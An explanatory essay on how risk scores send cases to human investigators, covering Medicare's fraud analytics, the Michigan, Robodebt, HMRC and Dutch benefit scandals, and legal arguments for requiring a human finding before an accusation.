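# Risk scores that send cases to human investigators: how they are designed, overseen and used

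## What a scored investigation queue is

A scored investigation queue is a way of deciding which cases a small number of human investigators will examine, and in what order. Tax offices, benefit agencies, child protection services and banks use them. The organisation trains a statistical model on cases it has already closed, then uses it to give each new case a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the case is to have a particular outcome, such as fraud. Investigators examine the cases with the highest scores and decide whether anything is wrong.

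Medicare, the US government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, has a very large queue of this kind. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays more than a billion claims a year from over 1.4 million providers, such as hospitals, doctors and firms that supply equipment like wheelchairs. The fullest account of how CMS looks for fraud among them is *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, wrote for a Senate committee. The main tool is the Fraud Prevention System, in use since 2011. It monitors 4.5 million claims a day, according to CMS's privacy assessment *Fraud Prevention System 2.0* (2024). MeriTalk reported that by November 2026 more than 300 models were monitoring providers' behaviour and alerting staff to anything outside the expected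 range.

CMS works this way for two reasons, and the simpler one is a shortage of staff. In FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now*, Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of the CMS centre that fights fraud, said her roughly 500 staff lack the "time or manpower" to review every claim. At 4.5 million claims a day, each of them would have to review 9,000 daily. A proper review is also slow because the provider has to send in medical records for clinicians and coders to read. Fewer than 1 percent of claims are reviewed this way.

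The other reason is that checking everyone would make every honest provider hand over records and wait for payment. Andy Slavitt, a former acting head of CMS, argued in Health Data Management's *Analytics System Identifies $820M in Improper Medicare Payments* that with good data an agency can fight fraud and still spare "the vast majority of physicians" the hassle. This is a fair argument as long as the model picks cases better than chance.

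### Models that score and rules that match

Two kinds of software search the claims, and they go wrong in different ways. A supervised classifier learns from past cases with recorded outcomes and estimates how closely a new case resembles the bad ones. An honest provider with an unusual practice can score high even though every record about it is correct. A data-matching rule checks records against a fixed condition, such as whether a patient appears in the register of deaths or whether a provider has billed for more than 24 hours of care in one day. When a rule gets a case wrong, either a record is false or the condition is flawed, and a person who complains can point out which.

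CMS uses both, along with simpler statistical checks that look for sudden jumps in billing or compare a provider with others in the same specialty or area. Medical coders and health professionals help design the checks because billing can also rise for legitimate reasons, such as a wave of seasonal illness.

Any of these tools can send a case to an investigator, but only rules can immediately refuse a payment. CMS calls such rules prepayment edits. GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) describes one that denies claims from physicians who misstate where they treated the patient, an error that raises the fee. Edits in the Fraud Prevention System denied nearly 324,000 claims in fiscal 2016. Each claim was denied for breaking a payment rule, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the physician lied. CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no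 authority to deny a claim based on analytics alone.

The automatic denials operate alongside the queue and make the agency's results harder to interpret. CMS reported $41.9 billion in Medicare savings for fiscal 2025, but 68 percent of that was cost avoidance, a category that includes both automated denials and the removal of providers. GAO, looking more narrowly at fraud investigations, reported that they prevented an estimated $11.9 billion in suspect payments over fiscal 2022 to 2024. The Fraud Prevention System had some part in cases worth about $2.1 billion of that. Even this is a generous estimate of the system's contribution, because CMS counts a case as linked whenever the system fed into the original lead, whether or not its information made any difference later.

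### One case, from training data to appeal

Some medical equipment suppliers' bills for urinary catheters have allegedly multiplied suddenly. According to CMS, 15 of these suppliers tried to bill Medicare for more than $4 billion in 2023 and 2024 for catheters that patients neither needed nor received.

The case begins before the supplier has sent any bills, when nobody knows anything about the supplier. Somebody chooses the past cases from which a model will learn and the label, meaning the recorded outcome it will learn to predict. Convictions would make a clean label, but they are few and arrive years late. The agency's own decisions are more plentiful. CMS officials told GAO that they assess each model by the leads it produces and the administrative actions that follow, which favors models that find what the agency already acts on. Another problem, known as selective labels, is that outcomes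 exist only for cases that somebody chose to investigate, so a fraud that nobody looked for appears in the data as an honest bill. One remedy is to add a control sample of randomly chosen cases to the queue, which lets the agency measure what the model adds and what it misses. CMS and the contractors who build its models are responsible for these choices.

Once the bills arrive, the system scores the supplier as a whole and generally does not judge single claims. At this point CMS has compared the bills with the supplier's own past billing, with similar suppliers and with old frauds, but nobody has asked a patient whether the catheters came. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 suppliers with a score of 30 percent have the outcome the model predicts. The score cannot establish whether a particular supplier billed falsely.

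Many agencies then use thresholds to divide the scores into tiers, such as high, medium and low, and handle all cases in a tier the same way. A score in the top tier produces a flag, which signals that somebody should look at the case but doesn't indicate what they will find. Managers set the thresholds and can change them. CMS once required its contractors to review every lead above a high-risk threshold, which sometimes led them to pursue schemes that were rare in their region. By 2017 it was replacing that rule with a quota requiring 45 percent of new investigations to start from the system.

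The flagged supplier then joins a queue, the ordered list of cases waiting for an investigator. In Medicare the investigators work for five regional contractors, and the system groups its alerts by provider and ranks them by risk before the contractors see them. Staff triage the alerts alongside complaints and referrals from other agencies. If they decide to open an investigation, CMS requires them to submit the lead for vetting within two business days. Triage is the first point at which a person can reject the system's assessment. Dropping a high-scoring lead is an override, a decision that goes against the score or tier. Staff can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

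The contractor then investigates by interviewing patients, visiting the premises and reading medical records, which gives the agency its first information about this supplier beyond what its bills contained. Contractors told GAO in 2017 that the Fraud Prevention System sped up the sorting of leads but generally not the investigations themselves, because a lead from the system needs the same visits and manual reviews as a lead from a telephone complaint. So investigators were treating the score as a reason to start an investigation and still had to collect the proof.

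The investigation produces a finding, which is a conclusion about a particular person based on evidence about that person. The contractor may find that the records do not support the bills and recommend that CMS recover the money or revoke the supplier's enrolment. CMS makes that decision and is accountable for it. A finding of fraud is harder to reach because fraud requires wilful misrepresentation. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but an improper payment may result from a clerical error. The contractor refers suspected fraud to the health department's inspector general, the Department of Justice may prosecute, and a court or other adjudicator determines whether fraud took place.

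An accusation, by contrast, is a statement, made to the supplier or to others, that the supplier has done wrong. Ideally it comes after the evidence, but Medicare's rules allow it to come earlier, because CMS can suspend a provider's payments during an investigation if there is a "credible allegation of fraud". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists "claims data mining" among the possible sources of such an allegation, provided that it has signs of reliability. CMS judges the reliability and, in an older text of the rule on the legal site Chan Robles, "is responsible for the decision". One of CMS's *Model Payment Suspension Letters* (2019) tells a provider that a suspension based on fraud has already taken effect, with no prior notice. A supplier will read this letter as an accusation.

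A supplier has a firmer right to contest one denied claim than a freeze on all its Medicare payments. If CMS gives advance notice of a freeze, the supplier normally has at least 15 days to object, under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Opportunity for rebuttal*. CMS must then give specific findings in its decision, but the supplier cannot appeal that decision, according to FindLaw's *Time limits for, and notification of, administrative determination after receipt of rebuttal*. Providers can appeal denied claims, and they win often enough that CMS has lowered its savings estimates to account for successful appeals.

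### Counting the errors

A small table with invented numbers shows how useful a flag is. Suppose a model scores 10,000 suppliers, 200 of whom are billing falsely, and flags 400.

| | Billing falsely | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,520 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome, is 2 percent. Precision, the share of flagged cases that have it, is 120 out of 400, or 30 percent. The other 280 flagged suppliers are false positives, meaning they are not billing falsely. The model also misses 80 of the 200 suppliers that are.

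The model is still a good one. If the agency had picked 400 suppliers at random, it would have expected to catch 8 dishonest ones. The model also correctly leaves 97 percent of honest suppliers unflagged. Yet seven in ten of the suppliers it flags are honest, so an investigator who opens a file from this queue will probably find nothing. This happens because there are 49 honest suppliers for every dishonest one, and even a small error rate across so many produces more false flags than correct ones.

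The same table illustrates Slavitt's argument. Checking everyone would burden 9,800 honest suppliers, while using the model burdens 280. But the model selects those 280 because something about them is unusual, whereas a random check would select suppliers by chance. Unless the unusual feature changes, they are likely to be selected again next year.

Nobody can fill in the whole table for Medicare itself. CMS reported that 44 percent of the investigations its system initiated in fiscal 2015 led to administrative action, and 38 percent in fiscal 2016, against targets of 42 and 45 percent. These figures resemble precision, but triage had already removed weak leads, and administrative action is not proof of fraud. More recently, in ExecutiveGov's *Brandt*, the agency's deputy administrator said that CMS has removed about 67 percent of flagged new enrollees for noncompliance. That figure needs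 the same caution, because CMS watches those enrollees for six months and would presumably find some noncompliance among unflagged ones if it watched them as closely. The "not flagged" row is even harder to fill in, because GAO knows of no reliable estimate of how much fraud there is in Medicare.

### Three uses of a score

The mildest use of a score is to order the queue. The investigator sees the case with the highest score first and examines it as she would any other. If the score is wrong, she wastes some time and an honest provider has to answer some questions.

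A score can also set how deeply an agency examines a case. CMS may review all of a provider's claims before payment, holding each bill until somebody has read the supporting records. The US student aid office asks applicants whom its system flags for extra proof of identity, and uses feedback from colleges to judge whether the screening is too sensitive. Britain's welfare department has a model that selects requests for benefit advances for closer review by staff. In these cases the score itself causes delay and paperwork for people before anyone has found a problem.

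The third use is to act on the person directly, by stopping money or refusing a service because the score is high. The Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, is the standard warning against treating suspicion as a finding. CMS has people review cases between the score and any action, and its officials insist that experts make the decision. But the time between a flag and its consequences has been shrinking. Since early 2025, a "war room" of CMS staff, lawyers and inspectors has met twice a week for three hours to make immediate decisions about payments in the highest-risk cases. Iwugo told FedScoop that before 2025 any legal risk was enough to stop the agency from acting, and that it now weighs the risk against the possible gain.

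A rule that CMS proposed in November 2026 would go further. According to Legal 500's *CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule Builds On New Exclusion And Enrollment Authorities* (2026), the agency could refuse or revoke a provider's enrolment after a change in majority ownership based only on a finding of "undue risk". That finding need not come from a model, but it is still a forecast about the provider, and CMS could act on it without showing that the provider had done anything wrong. The public has until January 19, 2027 to comment.

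## Cases in which a flag became an accusation

At CMS, people still review a case before a score leads to a penalty. Other agencies have skipped that review or kept it only in name. The best-documented cases are in Michigan, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands. In each place, an agency stopped or reclaimed people's benefits after a computer system flagged them, and later had to return much of the money.

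These case histories are good evidence of how harm happens, because the courts, auditors and inquiries that examined them could obtain internal documents and question officials. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because systems that work don't prompt inquiries. The Michigan, Australian and British systems compared sets of records or applied fixed rules instead of using a trained classifier, so they show what happens when an agency automates an accusation, but not how often classifiers err. Of the agencies in these cases, only the Dutch tax office used a trained risk model and sent the highest-scoring cases to officials.

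### Michigan's unemployment agency

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. One common signal was a mismatch between the wages reported by a claimant and those reported by an employer. Claimants report weekly and employers quarterly, so the software spread each quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks.

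Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefit for the other eight weeks of the quarter. She truthfully reports no wages for those eight weeks. Her employer reports $5,000 for the quarter, and the software spreads this evenly, assigning her $385 for every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing. This rule makes her look like somebody who hid two months of earnings, even though every record in her file is correct.

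Until August 2015 such a mismatch could become a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at it. The federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a suit by claimants against the system's contractors. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system entered a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the total from wages and tax refunds. According to Government Technology, the agency applied the same process to cases as far back as 2007, so people had to account for weeks they had worked six years before. A state audit concluded that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights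 state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Under pressure from the federal government, the state reviewed 22,427 of these cases, all of which the software had decided alone. It found that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

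The agency next reviewed about 28,000 other findings in which staff had taken some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement may explain why this rate was lower than the 93 percent for findings made by software alone. However, the agency did not divide the cases between people and software at random, so the cases that reached staff may have been stronger to begin with.

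The agency explained the reversals by saying that 72 percent of the overturned findings relied on averaged wages, a method that the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. Staff overturned these findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, and employers often would not. Some of the people whose findings the agency reversed may therefore have committed fraud, but the review showed that the agency had accused thousands of people of fraud without evidence that could support the charge.

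The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). According to Bridge Michigan, the system had flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. Michigan Advance reported that the state settled a lawsuit by some of them for $20 million in 2022 and awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract for a new system, which has since replaced MiDAS.

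### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake for longer and with many more people, in a scheme that Australians called Robodebt. From 2016 the Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly income that people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old, the department spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

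Averaging is accurate for people who earned the same amount all year, but many people on benefits are students, casual workers or people between jobs, whose income is irregular. A student who earned A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year.

The department had matched these records for years before Robodebt, but a compliance officer used to examine each discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips. Removing the officer let the department go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It also shifted the burden of proof from the government to the person who received the notice, who now had to show that no debt existed. The department added a recovery fee of 10 percent to many debts, hired private collectors and seized tax refunds.

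The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlikely to be lawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his decisions, but it applied them only to the people who had brought those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with debts calculated the same way never learned that somebody had won.

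Legal action ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not establish the debt of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. The next year it announced A$721 million in refunds. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at roughly A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

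The government had no lawful basis for its claims against these 433,000 people, though some of them had probably been overpaid at some point. A compliance officer with their payslips could have found out who and by how much. Robodebt replaced that check with a calculation, so nobody can now say what share of its flags were right.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), knew that airline passenger records were a weak signal that a family had moved abroad, and at first it designed its checks to allow for this. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom must live in the United Kingdom to receive it. Parents who move abroad often forget or neglect to say so, and HMRC may have no contact with them until the child is 16. In 2024 it gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, a random sample of 200,000 claimants to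 compare with the passenger records. The Home Office returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

Airlines collect these records before departure, so they include people who cancelled their trip. They also miss the return of anybody who flew out and came home by ferry or train. The Home Office warned HMRC not to use the data alone, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. During the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped the case if they found signs that the person still had a job in Britain. For everybody else, HMRC suspended payments at once and asked for proof of residence.

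HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, but the experienced staff it had counted on were not available, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for their temporary replacements. A workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy officials therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Nobody senior reviewed the decision. The Home Office data now covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some of the flagged parents had been abroad before the child in question was born.

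The National Audit Office counted what happened to the cases, as of April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payroll records showed a UK job | 527 | 5,327 |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Not eligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 |

In the pilot, staff checked payroll records before stopping payments, so the 527 people with a job in Britain never knew they had been flagged. In the rollout, 5,327 people with a job in Britain lost their payments before staff made that check. Skipping it was plainly a mistake, but it accounts for well under half of the eligible families who lost payments. Another 8,829 would have lost theirs even if staff had done the check on time. In the pilot, 1,411 eligible families lost their payments despite the check, and HMRC and the government board that approved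 the data sharing regarded the pilot as a success.

Excluding the payroll cases and the undecided ones, about half the families in the rollout were ineligible, which is close to the 50 percent that HMRC finds in its other child benefit checks. That precision is respectable for deciding which families to question, but poor for stopping payments, because the agency then cuts off one eligible family for every ineligible one. HMRC had assessed the effect on eligible families beforehand as a small administrative burden. Many of them received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions and had to supply bank statements, travel bookings, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary while their payments were stopped.

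HMRC told the auditors, correctly, that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff had suspended each payment by hand. But the manual step made little difference, because staff were following guidance and, without the payroll check, had little information that could have contradicted the flag. They used their own judgement only when a parent wrote back.

The errors were also spread unevenly. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and over the land border, so Britain has no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and confirmed that 744 were eligible, so the flag was correct in about 10 percent of cases. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few to reveal the pattern. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit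 crackdown as families impacted across the UK* found parents in England with the same problem after short trips abroad.

HMRC has revised its count of the families wronged. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data-sharing bungle* (2026) reported HMRC's figure that payments had been restored to 17,048 of 23,794 people, or 71 percent. HMRC withdrew that figure in March, but it is still in circulation. Staff had wrongly counted cases that they had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). HMRC's chief executive gave the latest count in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open.

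Timing affects such counts as much as bookkeeping does. Eligible parents had good reason to reply quickly, so their cases closed first. The share of closed cases that ended in a finding of ineligibility rose from 8 percent at the end of December 2025 to 41 percent at the end of February. Many of the later cases concerned people who had never replied, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Not replying is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because someone who has emigrated would not open a letter sent to their old address. But some people miss letters for other reasons. The number found ineligible has fallen from 9,600 to 9,300 since March as parents have asked HMRC to reconsider.

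HMRC responded faster than Michigan or Australia had. Within two to four weeks of seeing the problem, it brought back a simplified payroll check, let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone and apologised. It backdated the restored payments, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave parents a month to answer before stopping any payments. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible, so asking first does not seem to have stopped the checks from finding ineligible claims.

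Another British department is about to try something similar with bank data. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions announced, in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, that banks would flag accounts where a claimant might have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. The department states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", but its announcement opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice, which is a poor way to introduce a scheme that will also flag honest people.

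### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case is harder because the tax office, unlike the agencies in Michigan and Australia, used a trained model only to rank cases, and officials examined the ones at the top.

The Netherlands pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, which are often wrong. In 2013 the benefits arm of the tax office began scoring applications with what it called a risk classification model. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, in a 2020 investigation, and Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reconstructed how it worked. The office trained the model on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. As designed, this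 queue was much like Medicare's.

Amnesty found that the officials knew an application had scored high but not why. An investigator who knows that a supplier's billing tripled in a month can ask about that month, and can drop the case if the answer is good. The Dutch officials had no particular suspicion to test. They could only go through the whole file and ask the parents for more documents, and the high score gave them a continuing reason to think something was wrong. An official who checks enough childcare contracts, invoices and bank statements will usually find something questionable, such as a missing signature or a cash payment.

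The model gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials who suspected organised fraud also searched the records for applicants of particular nationalities. Citizenship had some bearing on entitlement, because a foreign parent has to be living in the country lawfully to receive the allowance, but the data protection authority concluded that the tax office did not need it to assess risk and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority fined the office €2.75 million in December 2021. The newspaper *Trouw* reported that the model had also given higher scores to people on low incomes, who receive the largest allowances and so had the most to lose from a review.

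The repayment rule turned these reviews into a disaster. The Dutch tax office read the law as all or nothing: a parent who could not account for the whole cost of the childcare had no right to any of the allowance. If a family received €12,000 for a year and could not prove that it had paid €400 of its own share, the office asked for the full €12,000 instead of the few hundred euros needed to correct the error. It could also label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. Appeals did little good, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the office's reading until October 2019.

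The all-or-nothing rule also means that precision, the usual measure of a risk model, would not have shown the harm. The family in the example did have a fault in its file, so an analyst would record the flag as correct, and the model's precision would go up. A model could be quite good at finding incomplete paperwork, and the office would still ruin people who had cheated nobody. Counting false positives would not reveal this, because the mistake lies in what the agency does after a true positive.

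It is unclear how much of the harm to blame on the model. Many families came to the office's attention without any need for a score, because officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of all its clients. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report concerned 232 families whose payments had stopped in this way. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's 2020 report, criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The affair is therefore weak evidence that a trained model does more damage than a human hunch, but much better evidence that manual review does not protect families when the reviewer cannot see the reason for the flag and a family can lose its whole allowance over the smallest fault.

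The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each affected parent at least €30,000. It had first expected about 26,000 claims to succeed, but by 2025 had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Dutch authorities have been warier since, though Amsterdam later piloted a risk model for welfare applications.

### A flag that nobody passed on

People who object to this caution can point to a case in which investigators reviewed a flag and wrongly decided that it did not justify an accusation. In June 2025, automated systems that scan for misuse, including the furthering of violence, flagged an account at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Eight months later the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher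 at a school, and then herself. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned the account without telling the police.

OpenAI has confirmed the outline. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the automated system had sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The ban achieved little, since the owner opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released her name. O'Leary also wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria, so that reviewers may refer a user who has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria,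 she said, OpenAI would have referred the account.

In OpenAI's account, the reviewers did their job and the threshold was too high. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that the victims' lawyers allege OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but were overruled by the team responsible for public relations and policy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. British Columbia has also sued, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. A lower threshold would fix the problem if OpenAI is right, but would change nothing if the plaintiffs are right, because the investigators had already reached the correct conclusion and someone else had the power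 to decide.

A lower threshold also harms people who will never appear in a lawsuit. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them write violent fiction, vent, or have dark thoughts they will never act on. Very few are planning a murder, so the base rate is far below the 2 percent in the table of invented suppliers. Even a careful reviewer working from chat logs will therefore send the police to many harmless people. In hindsight, this account clearly deserved a referral, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its reviewers closed in June 2025 whose owners never committed any violence.

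OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the figure. Without one, readers cannot tell whether 200 is many or few, or how many of those users the police thought dangerous. The company's reports, due to begin in early 2027, will be most useful if they also count the accounts that reviewers examined and decided not to refer.

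## Arguments from evidence and law for requiring a human finding

There are two arguments that even a good score should not become an accusation until somebody has investigated. They matter because Michigan and Australia relied on a bad calculation, so their defenders could answer that they only needed a better one. The first argument is about evidence and comes from the philosophy of law. The second rests on a rule already in force in Europe, where a regulator has imposed a very large fine for breaking it.

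### A score as evidence against one person

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a supplier a score of 30 percent. Most suppliers with that score are honest, but an accusation concerns only this supplier and is either true or false. To accuse her fairly, an agency needs evidence that would probably have been different if she were honest. According to this argument, the score is not such evidence, because an honest supplier with the same records would get the same score. So the agency needs better evidence than the score before it can accuse her.

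The dispute over this argument is mainly about its demand for evidence that would have turned out differently if the accusation were false. Philosophers test that demand on cases where an accusation is probably true but still seems unfair. Few people dispute the part of the argument that follows from the definition of calibration.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid to get in. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator. In a civil court they need to show only that their claim is more likely than not, and the chance that this man did not pay is 50.1 percent. If that is enough, the organisers can sue all 1,000 spectators in turn and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

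The blue bus example comes from a real lawsuit. In 1945 the highest court of Massachusetts considered the claim of a woman who said that a bus had forced her car off the road at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run a route on that street. The court held that favourable odds were not enough. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe, an American law professor, simplified the facts so that a blue bus injures somebody and the defendant runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Tribe thought that the victim should normally lose even if the share were 99 percent. A victim who offers only the defendant's share of the buses has either not looked for better evidence or has found some that points elsewhere, and a court that notices this should lower its estimate of the probability that the defendant's bus was responsible.

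Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that individualized and statistical evidence differ in what causes them. If a witness reports reading the company's name on the bus that hit the victim, she does so because the name was there. But the company would have four-fifths of the town's buses whichever bus was involved.

Thomson's test does not rule out risk scores altogether, because some of the data that go into them can pass it and some cannot. If a supplier's catheter bills tripled because she started inventing patients, the fraud caused the increase. Her nationality and postcode would be the same whether or not she committed fraud. A classifier can combine both kinds of data in one score, and an investigator who sees only the score, as the Dutch childcare officials did, cannot tell which kind raised it.

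The main reply to these arguments is that all evidence is probabilistic. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence that seems specific to an individual case also rests on generalizations. A court believes an eyewitness because witnesses who see something close up and in good light are usually right. If such witnesses are right four times in five, their testimony gives the same 80 percent probability as the share of the buses. The strength of DNA evidence depends on how rare a genetic profile is in the population, and courts convict on it.

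Thomson could accept most of Schauer's reply, because her test concerns where evidence comes from, not how certain it is. DNA at a crime scene passes the test because the culprit left it there. But the reply does refute the simpler claim that a score has no bearing on the individual. If a well-calibrated model gives someone a 95 percent probability of wrongdoing, that is a good reason to suspect her, and a better one than many eyewitness accounts.

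One reason not to accuse people on odds alone is that it would weaken the incentive to obey the law, as David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher pointed out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A spectator who will be sued for the ticket price whether he pays or climbs the fence has less reason to pay.

A simpler reason to check is that agencies can almost always get better evidence. Cohen had to stipulate that nobody could find out who had paid, but an agency can ask for a payslip, telephone a patient or write to a school. When a phone call would give a better answer and a mistaken accusation would take away a family's income, skipping the call is careless, whether or not statistics alone could justify a finding in principle. The case for checking is weaker where a check is expensive or the consequence is trivial. For example, a bank that holds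 a card payment until the customer confirms it by text message doesn't need an investigator.

The odds that a flag is correct are often poor. HMRC's travel data, for example, were right about half the time, excluding people who turned out to have a job in Britain.

The argument so far does not require a human, because it calls only for evidence about the person, which software can collect. HMRC might have had a program run the payroll check that it judged too complicated for temporary staff. The case for a human investigator also depends on the premise that somebody must be able to notice when the rule itself is wrong. Michigan's software applied its averaging rule perfectly, but an official with a claimant's weekly payslips could have seen that the rule made no sense for her. Better software might learn to detect a bad rule, but a court or minister could not hold it accountable for having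 applied one.

### Article 22 and the credit score rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The exception for national law could be wide, because the regulation's preamble includes preventing fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which governments may authorise automated decisions. Article 22 would therefore not necessarily stop a parliament from letting software cut off benefits.

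European regulators said in 2018 guidance that an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance left open what happens when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated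 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would be unable to.

This ruling should worry any agency whose investigators nearly always confirm the flag. Under the court's reasoning, the score may then count as the decision, even if a person signs off on each case. Article 22 also requires the consequence to be serious, and stopping someone's benefit clearly qualifies. The court did not settle whether an investigation alone is serious enough. A score that only moves a file up the queue is probably outside Article 22.

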